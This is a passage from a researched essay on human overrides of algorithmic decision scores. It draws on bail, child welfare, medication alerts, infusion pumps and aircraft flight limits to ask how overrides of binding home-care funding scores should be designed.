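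In both studies, doctors still did the whole examination themselves, but users of a binding score stop making the decision. The Arkansas nurses who used to set weekly hours of care got no more practice at it once the algorithm took over, and a nurse hired later would have had none. If a state let such nurses override a binding score ten years after introducing it, few of them might know how many hours a person like Tammy Dobbs needs.

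### When the user cannot depart from the score

In nearly all of this research, participants could ignore the advice. None of these studies gave one group a binding score and another group the same score as advice, so they can't show whether people notice fewer errors when they can't act on them.

Losing the power to override a score probably affects how well clinicians notice errors. Checking takes effort, and an assessor who can't change the result has less reason to do it. The people who corrected fewer labels when corrections took more work faced a much smaller obstacle than a legal ban. The loss may also have an opposite effect. A prescriber who defers to a high Narx Score is partly protecting herself from blame, and someone with no decision to defend might find it easier to admit that a score looks wrong.

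Allegheny County's records could help show whether requiring a supervisor's approval makes staff less likely to depart from mistaken scores. Staff needed approval to depart from a score only for families above the threshold of 18, but families just below it are almost as much at risk as families just above it. If staff departed from mistaken scores less often just above the threshold, the approval rule would probably be part of the reason, though the word "mandatory" on the screen might also have influenced them.

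An experiment would be better. Australia's health department could give assessors recorded practice interviews, some with deliberately wrong classes, and tell half the assessors that the class was final and the other half that they could change it. It could then ask everyone which results they doubted. The department could do this without changing the law because no real client's funding would depend on the answers.

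## Whether letting people overrule a score improves decisions

The experiments with wrong advice mostly measured how often clinicians accepted a wrong result. Whether overrides improve decisions also depends on how often people reject a right one, and psychologists have had doubts about expert judgement for 70 years.

### Why formulas usually do at least as well as experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting from facts about a person. In clinical prediction an expert thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues, while in statistical prediction someone puts the facts into a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

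Four decades later, Grove and Meehl counted 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly more accurate than the experts in 64 of them, about equally accurate in another 64, and clearly less accurate in 8. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, the formula substantially outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of studies, and the experts substantially outperformed the formula in 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, which counts against the view that meeting the client improves an assessor's judgement.

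Much of the formula's advantage comes from giving the same answer to the same facts. Kahneman and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, cite a finding that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg showed how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used a personality test to judge whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg built a formula to imitate each psychologist's judgements. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the psychologists lacked, so the gain must have come from applying the same weights every time. This offers some support for Australia's home-care algorithm, which apparently rests on experts' estimates of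 need rather than on outcomes, because a formula built that way could still be more accurate than those experts.

A binding score also makes people's outcomes depend less on who handles their case. Judges in Virginia had an advisory risk score for sentencing, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that they varied widely in whether and how they followed it. Two defendants with the same score could therefore be treated differently depending on the judge. Australia's government defends its override ban as a way to avoid this kind of inconsistency.

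But consistency helps less if the rule is bad, because a formula that gives too little weight to memory loss does so for everyone with dementia. The 136 studies also compared a formula alone with experts alone, whereas an assessor with an override sees the formula's answer first and can accept it in every ordinary case.

### The professor's broken leg

Meehl himself made the best-known argument for overrides. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for past data to show their effect.

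When Mrs A's husband goes into hospital, her assessor has a fact of this kind, and an override would let the assessor act on it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) likewise argues for letting judges overrule an algorithm when its data contains errors or the case is unusual. It adds that some people regard human decisions as more legitimate, which is a reason to keep an override even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

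Meehl's broken-leg example works because the fact is certain and its effect is almost certain. An assessor's feeling that a client "won't cope" is uncertain, and so is its effect. Meehl feared that clinicians would find exceptions too often, and a 1984 experiment by Leli and Filskov supports his concern. Clinicians used test results to identify patients with progressive brain disease, and some also saw a statistical rule's answer, which they could follow or ignore.

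| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 83% |
| Experienced clinicians without the rule | 58% |
| Experienced clinicians who saw the rule's answer | 75% |
| Inexperienced clinicians without the rule | 63% |
| Inexperienced clinicians who saw the rule's answer | 68% |

The rule's answer helped both groups, but both would have done better to follow it every time. However, they had only the test results to go on, so they couldn't have noticed a relevant fact that the rule didn't take into account.

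Doctors seeing a patient often have information that the score lacks. Alur and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. They paired patients who looked almost identical on the data behind a standard risk score for the condition. If the doctors had no further information, swapping their decisions within each pair should not have changed how well the decisions matched what later happened. It did, so the doctors were apparently using something the score lacked. Yet the score was arguably still more accurate overall, because the doctors lost more accuracy through their other judgements than they gained from the extra information.

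A score can sometimes incorporate what clinicians know. Rossetti and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested software that generates warnings from the extra measurements and comments nurses record when they are worried about a patient. In a randomised trial covering more than 60,000 hospital stays, patients on wards with the software were about a third less likely to die. The trial did not test overrides, but it is good evidence that nurses' concern contains information about patients. Designers can add a signal that occurs on every ward, but only a person can deal with rare misfortunes, because a score can't include a term for each one.

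### How selective users have to be

A little algebra shows when the gains from overrides outweigh the losses. Let e be the share of scores that are wrong, h the share of those wrong scores that users overrule, and f the share of right scores that they overrule. Assume for now that all errors cost the same and that overruling a wrong score always produces the right decision. Among N cases:

errors fixed = N × e × h

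errors made = N × (1 − e) × f

Overrides help if they fix more errors than they make. Dividing both sides of that inequality by N × e × f gives the condition:

h ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

If 10% of scores are wrong, the right-hand side is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so for overruling to improve decisions, users must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong score as a right one. The table shows this for 1,000 cases, with 100 wrong scores and 900 right ones.

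| | Users overrule 60% of wrong scores and 10% of right ones | Users overrule 60% of wrong scores and 5% of right ones |
|---|---|---|
| h ÷ f | 6 | 12 |
| Errors fixed | 60 | 60 |
| Errors made | 90 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 130 | 85 |

A binding score would leave 100 wrong decisions. Users who leave correct scores alone nine times in ten increase that number, because correct scores are so much more common than wrong ones. Overriding reduces wrong decisions only if more than half of all overrides are correct. In the first column, 60 of 150 overrides are correct, and in the second, 60 of 105 are.

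Better scores are harder to improve on. If only 2% of scores are wrong, users must overrule wrong scores at more than 49 times the rate they overrule right ones, so users who catch 60% of the errors can overrule only about 1% of the right scores before decisions get worse. If 30% are wrong, 2.4 times the rate is enough. Experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the system, and worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate.

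Errors seldom cost the same. If a false override costs K times as much as leaving a wrong score in place, the condition becomes:

h ÷ f > K × (1 − e) ÷ e

If leaving someone like Mrs A with too little help does twice as much harm as giving someone too much, and every override adds hours of help, then K is one half and the threshold falls from 9 to 4.5. Even the less selective users then do some good, because the 60 errors they fix count double and outweigh the 90 they make. If a false override does twice as much harm as a wrong score, the threshold rises to 18 and even the more selective users do harm. In liver allocation, moving a patient up the list by mistake can lead to another patient's death, so K is unlikely to be small.

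The assumption that overruling a wrong score corrects it fits a yes-or-no decision better than a choice among eight funding classes. An assessor might correctly reject class 4 but choose class 7 when class 5 was right. If only 80% of overrides of wrong scores reach the right answer, and the rest are neither better nor worse than the score, the more selective users correct 48 errors and introduce 45, which hardly justifies the assessors' time.

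Nobody has published e, h or f for Australian home care. Both sides of that dispute are guessing at all three.

### What happened when bail judges overruled an algorithm

The most careful measurement of overrides comes from American bail courts, where judges decide whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial, and many see an algorithm's recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges got two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for being arrested again. Bail suits this kind of study because the law there gives judges one aim, to release most people while keeping both kinds of misconduct low.

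Overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose Judge K releases 80 of every 100 defendants. To find out whether her overrides help, the researchers need to compare those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm rates as safest. But she has jailed some of the algorithm's 80, so the researchers can't observe how they would have behaved.

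The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge got a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the researchers could see how almost all of that group behaved when free. By comparing lenient and strict judges, they could estimate the missing outcomes for Judge K. Without random assignment, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

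They also compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a judge who prefers to jail fewer people will see more misconduct even if she is just as good at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The results were similar for each type of misconduct and for defendants of different races and ages. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cautions that the study had only 62 judges, so only about six beat the algorithm.

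Those six or so judges had no more experience than their colleagues, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues tested why the results differed, much as Goldberg had. They built a formula that imitated the judges' decisions using only facts that were also available to the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than the formula that imitated them, as Goldberg's psychologists had, while the stronger judges did better, which suggests they knew something useful about the defendants that was not in the algorithm's data.

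The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. After a defendant in another case was arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges placed more on mental health, drug use and money.

A ban on overrides would therefore have helped in most of these courtrooms and done harm in a few. Allowing overrides only by people who use them well might work better, but identifying those people took years of recorded outcomes and a court that assigned cases at random. Home-care agencies have no comparable record of what happened to their assessors' clients.

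The finding also depends on what counts as a good decision. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from the first randomised trial of a bail score, in which judges saw the score in only some cases. Randomisation let the researchers measure how the score affected judges' decisions, but they had to rely on statistical assumptions to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Their results suggested that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. If so, judges who released people against its advice were improving on it. Home care has more aims than bail does, including safety, independence and relief for the family, and an assessor who departs from the formula may be pursuing an aim it leaves out.

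### Whether overrides make decisions fairer

Overrides can also change who bears the errors. In Kentucky, a bail score was meant to increase releases. *Ghosting the Machine* recounts earlier research finding that judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial gaps widened and total releases did not rise. In Virginia, the sentencing score would have lengthened young people's sentences because youth predicts reoffending, but judges prevented some of this increase by departing from the score.

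Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County seem to have made a score's effects fairer. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared what staff did with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. After the county supplied corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the whole comparison. The figures below come from the second comparison, and those for the tool alone assume an investigation of every child it rated as high risk.

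| Children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff kept the racial gap far below what the tool would have produced, partly by discounting facts that the tool counted against a family. The research team's GroupLens article, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years earlier was irrelevant to the present report.

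The comparison somewhat favors the staff. The tool acting alone would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the staff investigated about 47%, and a higher threshold for the tool might have narrowed its disparity. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the release rate fixed. The first two rows of the table also show roughly the same disparity in staff decisions with the tool as without it, so the overrides mostly prevented a new disparity and did little to reduce the existing one.

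A score can also reduce disparities in the decisions of the people who use it. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to an algorithm narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that workers may have relied on a low score instead of a stereotype.

The Allegheny data can't show whether overrides made decisions more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right about 51.0% of children and the staff about 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right about 48.4% and the staff about 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better. They judged each decision by whether the child later went into foster care. The county has that outcome for every child, whereas in bail some outcomes are missing. But an investigation can itself lead to foster care, so the decision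 affects the outcome used to judge it. The staff were also not trying to predict foster care.

The software fault that gave the same staff wrong scores allows a rough check of the condition. Staff closed 43% of the cases wrongly labelled "mandatory", and about a third of all cases with that label. If a correctly computed label is always the right decision, then h ÷ f is about 1.3, and overrides would help only if more than four labels in ten were mistaken. Few people who work in child protection would accept that premise, because a correct calculation can still call for a pointless investigation. The result depends heavily on what counts as a wrong score, and a health department that counts only miscalculated scores as wrong will find that most overrides are errors.

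### Evidence from medicine

There are fewer medical studies of overrides, and they fill in the missing outcomes in different ways. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause strokes, and guidelines recommend blood thinners based on a simple points score. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) used data from randomised trials of the drugs to estimate which patients benefit, so they did not have to observe the same patient with and without treatment. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the result, most departures from the guidelines had no justification in measurable differences between patients, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But a doctor may know that a patient keeps falling or forgets his pills, and the trials may not have recorded this.

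Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other patients did. This could mean that doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, or that they overrate their own judgement. The study did not establish which.

In an experiment, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an algorithm's predictions and found that, on average, these made correct decisions more likely only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background. Because the experiment used existing images, the researchers could compare every decision about an image with the same reference diagnosis, and no outcome was missing.

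The largest recent field evidence is from breast screening. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, followed more than 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists used AI software for over half of them and were free to disagree when it labelled a mammogram as normal. They sent about 8,000 of the mammograms labelled normal for further discussion and recalled about 1,900 women for tests, 20 of whom had cancer.

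These overrides led to roughly 94 needless recalls for each cancer found, which is a bad result if all errors are equally serious. But a needless recall means a worrying week and perhaps a biopsy, while a missed cancer can kill. The overrides were worth making if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as a needless recall, and many patients would probably say it is.

The software also prompted the radiologists to look again at mammograms that they had marked as normal but it had rated as highly suspicious. They accepted about a quarter of roughly 4,000 such alerts, which led to the discovery of 204 cancers. There was no immediate way to tell whether they were right to reject the others, because a woman who is not recalled has no biopsy and a cancer may take years to become apparent.

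All of these studies concern diagnosis or treatment. There is even less evidence on funding and hours of care, because there is no agreement on the right number of hours.

### Why a little control makes people accept a score

People often refuse to use a formula once they have seen it make mistakes, even if they make worse mistakes themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people some control over the result would change that. Participants used nine facts about each high-school student to predict the student's percentile rank on a maths test, and earned more money for better predictions. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model. The researchers told them the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

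| What participants could do if they chose the model | Chose it in the first experiment (288 people) | Chose it in the second (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of its 20 predictions | 73% | not tested |
| Move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 | not tested | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 | not tested | 68% |

Giving people a little control over an algorithm's predictions made them much more likely to accept them, and more control hardly raised acceptance further. The right to adjust predictions also raised acceptance when they came from another person, increasing the share of people who used them from 21% to 41%.

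Participants who could adjust the model also predicted more accurately, because more of them chose to use it. Those who declined it relied on their own predictions, which were worse. Nobody can decline a binding score, so allowing adjustments can't improve decisions in this way, and the result isn't evidence for allowing overrides.

A third experiment came closer to the choice a health department faces. At first, half of the 818 participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Participants who could not change the predictions were the least satisfied, but they were clearly more accurate than those who could change them freely and at least as accurate as those who could make limited changes.

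In a second round, participants chose their own method. Those who chose limited adjustment missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who could adjust it freely, and 24.5 for those who worked alone. Limited adjustment therefore did not detectably reduce accuracy, though people who choose different methods may differ in other ways.

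Participants saw the same nine facts that the model used, so they could not know about anything it missed, such as a student's broken leg. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks. A health department can infer from their experiments that assessors will probably resent a score less if they can change it a little, but not whether the changes will be right.

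Participants also accepted the model almost as readily when they could move its predictions by 2 percentiles as when they could move them by 10, which is a reason to be wary of token powers. An assessor who could adjust Mr B's budget by 2% might be content with the system, even though moving him up a single class would raise it by a third.

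## How to design an override

An override that lets an assessor change Mr B's budget by 2% has little in common with one that lets her place him in any class she likes. Anyone who designs an override has to settle seven things:

- Who may use it, such as the assessor, a delegate or a panel.
- In which direction. A British transplant surgeon can decline a liver for her patient but cannot move him up the list.
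- How far the new result may be from the original one.
- On what grounds. The rule may ask only for clinical judgement, or it may require a fact from a fixed list.
- With whose approval. American transplant programmes have to persuade a national board, whereas a doctor who dismisses a drug warning usually needs nobody's consent.
- How fast it works. An Australian assessor can refer a doubtful class to the health department, but the client lives with the result until the department answers.
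- What the system records, which may be only a click, or also the reason and what later happened to the patient.

One design choice in an override can cancel another. If only a supervisor may approve overrides and she goes home at five, the night staff cannot override the score.

### Why doctors dismiss most drug warnings

Hospitals have the most experience of overrides in medication ordering. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results. If it finds a conflict, it may display a soft stop, which the doctor can pass, sometimes after giving a reason, or a hard stop. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as one that the user cannot pass at all, or can pass only if a third party overrides it. *Implementation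 of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* instead applies the term to any prompt that demands a response.

Override rates for drug warnings are a poor guide to how often assessors would override a score, because a doctor's order goes ahead unless the warning changes her mind, while a score takes effect unless the assessor acts. The rates are better evidence of how busy people respond when software requires a click, a reason or a colleague's approval.

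Doctors override most soft stops. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found an average override rate of 90% for warnings about interacting drugs. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found an average of 80%. Rates in the preprint's individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%, so neither average reliably predicts the rate at a particular hospital.

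A high override rate can mean that doctors are careless or that the warnings are bad. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies of whether overrides were appropriate, usually as judged afterwards by pharmacists or doctors. For warnings about drug interactions, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

| Warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
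|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Interacting drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors were usually right to override allergy warnings and usually wrong to override kidney warnings, though they overrode both almost equally often. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed this difference.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, show how such habits can form. Prescribers at a large Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy warnings they received in 2023. Only 9.7% of the warnings were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, usually after staff had recorded the allergy. Most of these overrides were probably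 right. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions, so the seriousness of a warning made almost no difference to whether they overrode it.

The software asked for a reason each time, and the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Doctors told Masud and colleagues that they often expect the warning to be false and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

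Reasons are more useful when people write them in their own words. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 60% of the 1,243 alerts, mostly by choosing a plan from a list, such as repeating the measurement. In the 98 comments they typed, some doctors wrote that another doctor should deal with the matter, and others that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. The hospital could fix these problems by sending the alert to someone else or recording the intolerance.

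Whether soft stops help patients is uncertain. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, reviewed eight controlled studies of drug interaction warnings, with 43,413 patients in total. The warnings modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not clearly reduce harmful interactions or deaths.

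### A trial of a stop that was almost hard

In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing a much stronger barrier, which they called a "nearly hard stop". The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can increase the effect of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, enough to cause serious bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the barrier blocked an order for both drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed them.

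A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a new stop on a drug order or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist called to warn of the danger. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) with the new stop and 20 of 148 (14%) with usual practice.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because the stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed promptly. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

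Clinicians with the new stop dropped 111 orders. At the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26. So the stop prevented roughly 85 more risky orders and delayed four treatments, or one delay for every 21 orders prevented. The trial did not measure how many of the 85 patients would have bled, so it does not show whether the benefit justified the delays. It also counted any dropped order as a success, presumably even when the patient needed both drugs. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive both, sometimes for good reason, as with some people who have HIV.

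The hospitals kept the pharmacist's call. It changed far fewer orders, but doctors could explain a good reason to someone who understood it.

A second trial from the same group suggests that the inconvenience made the difference. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a milder alert for warfarin ordered with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to the alert but could easily continue with the order. They dropped the order about a quarter of the time, no more often than colleagues who saw an ordinary passive warning. The drugs differed between the trials, so the comparison is loose.

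### Which actions deserve a hard stop

Powers and colleagues reviewed the research on hard stops and concluded that they are sometimes appropriate but need careful testing with users. They found problems including delays to care and staff avoiding the part of the software that contained the stop. According to TechTarget, a trade publisher, clinicians in one study accepted the stops, probably because they were rare.

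Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, have soft limits, which a nurse can dismiss, and hard limits, which she cannot. A dose outside the recommended range triggers a soft limit, and a more extreme dose triggers a hard one. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions from 2014 to 2020. Nurses overrode 93% of the soft limits. Hard limits appeared in only 2.5% of infusions but accounted for 68% of the times an alert led to a change in the programming.

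The researchers, who all work for the pump maker Baxter, call these changes "good catches", but they count every hard limit as one and cannot tell whether the first dose was wrong. A nurse can also get around a hard limit by switching the pump to its basic mode, which has no drug limits. Nurses ran 542,051 infusions in basic mode, and nobody knows how many of those followed a hard limit. When someone leaves a checking system to avoid one stop, the patient loses its other checks too.

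Hard stops suit actions that are almost never right. Conventional amphotericin B, an antifungal drug, can kill at doses that are normal for newer versions of the same drug, so safety specialists recommend a hard stop above 1.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The limit only prevents a disastrous dose, and the doctor still chooses any dose below it.

For less clear-cut dangers, hospitals can show fewer soft stops. Bakker and colleagues did this in nine Dutch intensive-care units by limiting drug-interaction warnings to the combinations specialists considered high-risk. Staff then gave 12% fewer of these high-risk combinations, and Bell and colleagues report that patients also spent less time in intensive care.

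### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Aircraft designers have argued about hard and soft limits since the 1980s. In the Airbus A320 and later Airbus airliners, computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. In normal operation, they keep the aircraft within set limits, however hard the pilot pulls. For example, they prevent it from banking beyond 67 degrees or slowing until the wings stall and lose lift. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which the pilot can override with force. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank more steeply by pushing harder.

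Hard limits protect passengers from a confused or frightened pilot. They also let a pilot who sees a hillside ahead pull back fully at once, without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling. Limits the pilot can override are better if the computer is wrong, or if an emergency calls for something the designers did not foresee.

The crash of a Bombardier Q400 near Buffalo in February 2009 shows the danger of a limit that users can override. When the aircraft flew too slowly, the captain pulled the nose up, which made a stall more likely. An automatic device pushed his control column forward to lower the nose, but he overpowered it, and all 49 people on board and one on the ground died.

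Supporters of limits that pilots can override often cite a Boeing 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive with a force about five times that of gravity, which damaged the tail, and landed safely. Airbus computers would have limited the force to 2.5 times gravity. But nobody has shown that a gentler pull would have failed, and limits on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

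Hard limits are most dangerous when they act on false data. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent wrong readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow, and the computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back on his stick, at first with no apparent effect. At least 110 passengers were injured. In November 2014 two frozen sensors caused a similar dive on a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the captain had to keep pulling on his stick to hold it level. After technicians on the ground helped the crew find the cause, they regained normal control by switching off one of the units that supplied the data.

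The same accident can support both sides of the argument. When an A320 lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in January 2009, its captain could pull back fully without risk of stalling. American investigators also found that the software had slightly limited his final attempts to raise the nose before the aircraft hit the water. All 155 people on board survived. Accident totals cannot show which approach is safer, because the aircraft also differ in their cockpits, routes and crews.

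The Airbus A320's computers intervene only at the edge of safe flight, and the pilot chooses the bank angle everywhere else. Australia's home-care rules are stricter because they fix every person's class. A score that worked like the A320 would set a range of classes and let the assessor choose within it. There is also less reason to trust a hard limit on home care, because nobody can measure how many hours of help are enough for Mr B the way engineers can measure the load at which a wing breaks.

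The Lufthansa crew could remove the false data because they had a switch for it. Correcting the record removes false data from a score's inputs, but users also need a remedy when the inputs are correct and the score is still wrong.

### Five ways to let users change a score

The simplest design is a bounded adjustment, which lets the assessor move the result by a fixed amount, such as one funding level. This limits both the harm from a wrong override and the benefit of a correct one, so a person placed three levels too low will still be two levels short after the adjustment. If assessors come to grant the adjustment as a courtesy, nearly everyone will get it except people with the strictest assessors.

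Such uneven use is hard to interpret from totals. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Emergency staff overrode 4% of the warnings and rheumatologists 57%. This difference may come from the patients rather than from prescribers' attitudes. Prescribers overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such a drug before and 4% of the rest, and rheumatologists probably see many more patients who already know they can take these drugs.

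An upward-only override makes sense where too little care does more harm than too much. It protects people like Mrs A from a tired assessor who wants to close a case cheaply. But every such override costs money, and a department that must stay within its budget may make the formula less generous for everyone. People whose assessors never use the override would then get less than before. In liver allocation, moving one patient up takes an organ from somebody else, so an upward-only rule needs an independent reviewer.

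A second reader can catch a false override before it takes effect. The reader should record a view before seeing the first person's answer, or the approval may become a formality. The main risk is delay, as in the Philadelphia trial. A deadline helps, and the override could take effect provisionally if the second reader has not answered within two working days. The second reader also needs different knowledge from the first, which is one reason researchers have suggested sending some drug warnings to pharmacists, as *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* notes.

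For emergencies, a system can let the user act at once and have someone review the decision later. Many hospitals keep medicines in locked electronic cabinets, which normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the order. In an emergency, a nurse can override the lock. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, found that nurses often used the override when nothing was urgent. Some wanted to avoid a queue, and others were unsure when the rules allowed it.

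Habitual use of an emergency override can be fatal. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, could not find a sedative in the medication cabinet under its brand name, Versed. She used the cabinet's override, searched for "VE" and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She gave it to Charlene Murphey, a patient waiting for a scan, who died. Vaught said that staff routinely overrode the cabinets at the time. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. To reserve an override for emergencies, a hospital has to review its use promptly and fix the problems that make staff need it on ordinary days.

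When a score sets funding, emergency access could give a client extra hours of help immediately, which would expire after two weeks unless a reviewer confirmed them. The expiry date would discourage routine use, but the client could lose that help if the reviewer is slow.

The last design uses the reasons people give for overriding a score to improve the score. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning about unchecked medication lists that appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Someone who read the doctors' reasons could have spotted the problem quickly. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts for blood thinners, staff watched the responses closely, found that missing data had caused 16 of 243 alerts,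 and quickly fixed two design faults.

Users tend to click through a reason field routinely, as the Alabama hospital found. Leaving out the default option and asking for one written sentence would help, if overrides are rare enough for people to write it. Designers also should not assume that every override was right. A model retrained to match the results after overrides will learn the assessors' mistakes along with their knowledge.

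### A worked example

Suppose an invented funding score places people in one of five levels, worth 3, 6, 10, 15 or 21 hours of help a week. The agency that runs it adopts these rules:

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who | The assessor who interviewed the person |
| Direction | Up only |
| How far | One level |
| Grounds | A specific fact that the form does not ask about |
| Approval | None for one level; a senior assessor must agree to more, within two working days |
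| Speed | Takes effect the same day |
| Record | The score and its version, the new level, a reason from a short list and one sentence of explanation |
| Audit | A second assessor visits a random sample of clients within four weeks and chooses a level without seeing the earlier results |

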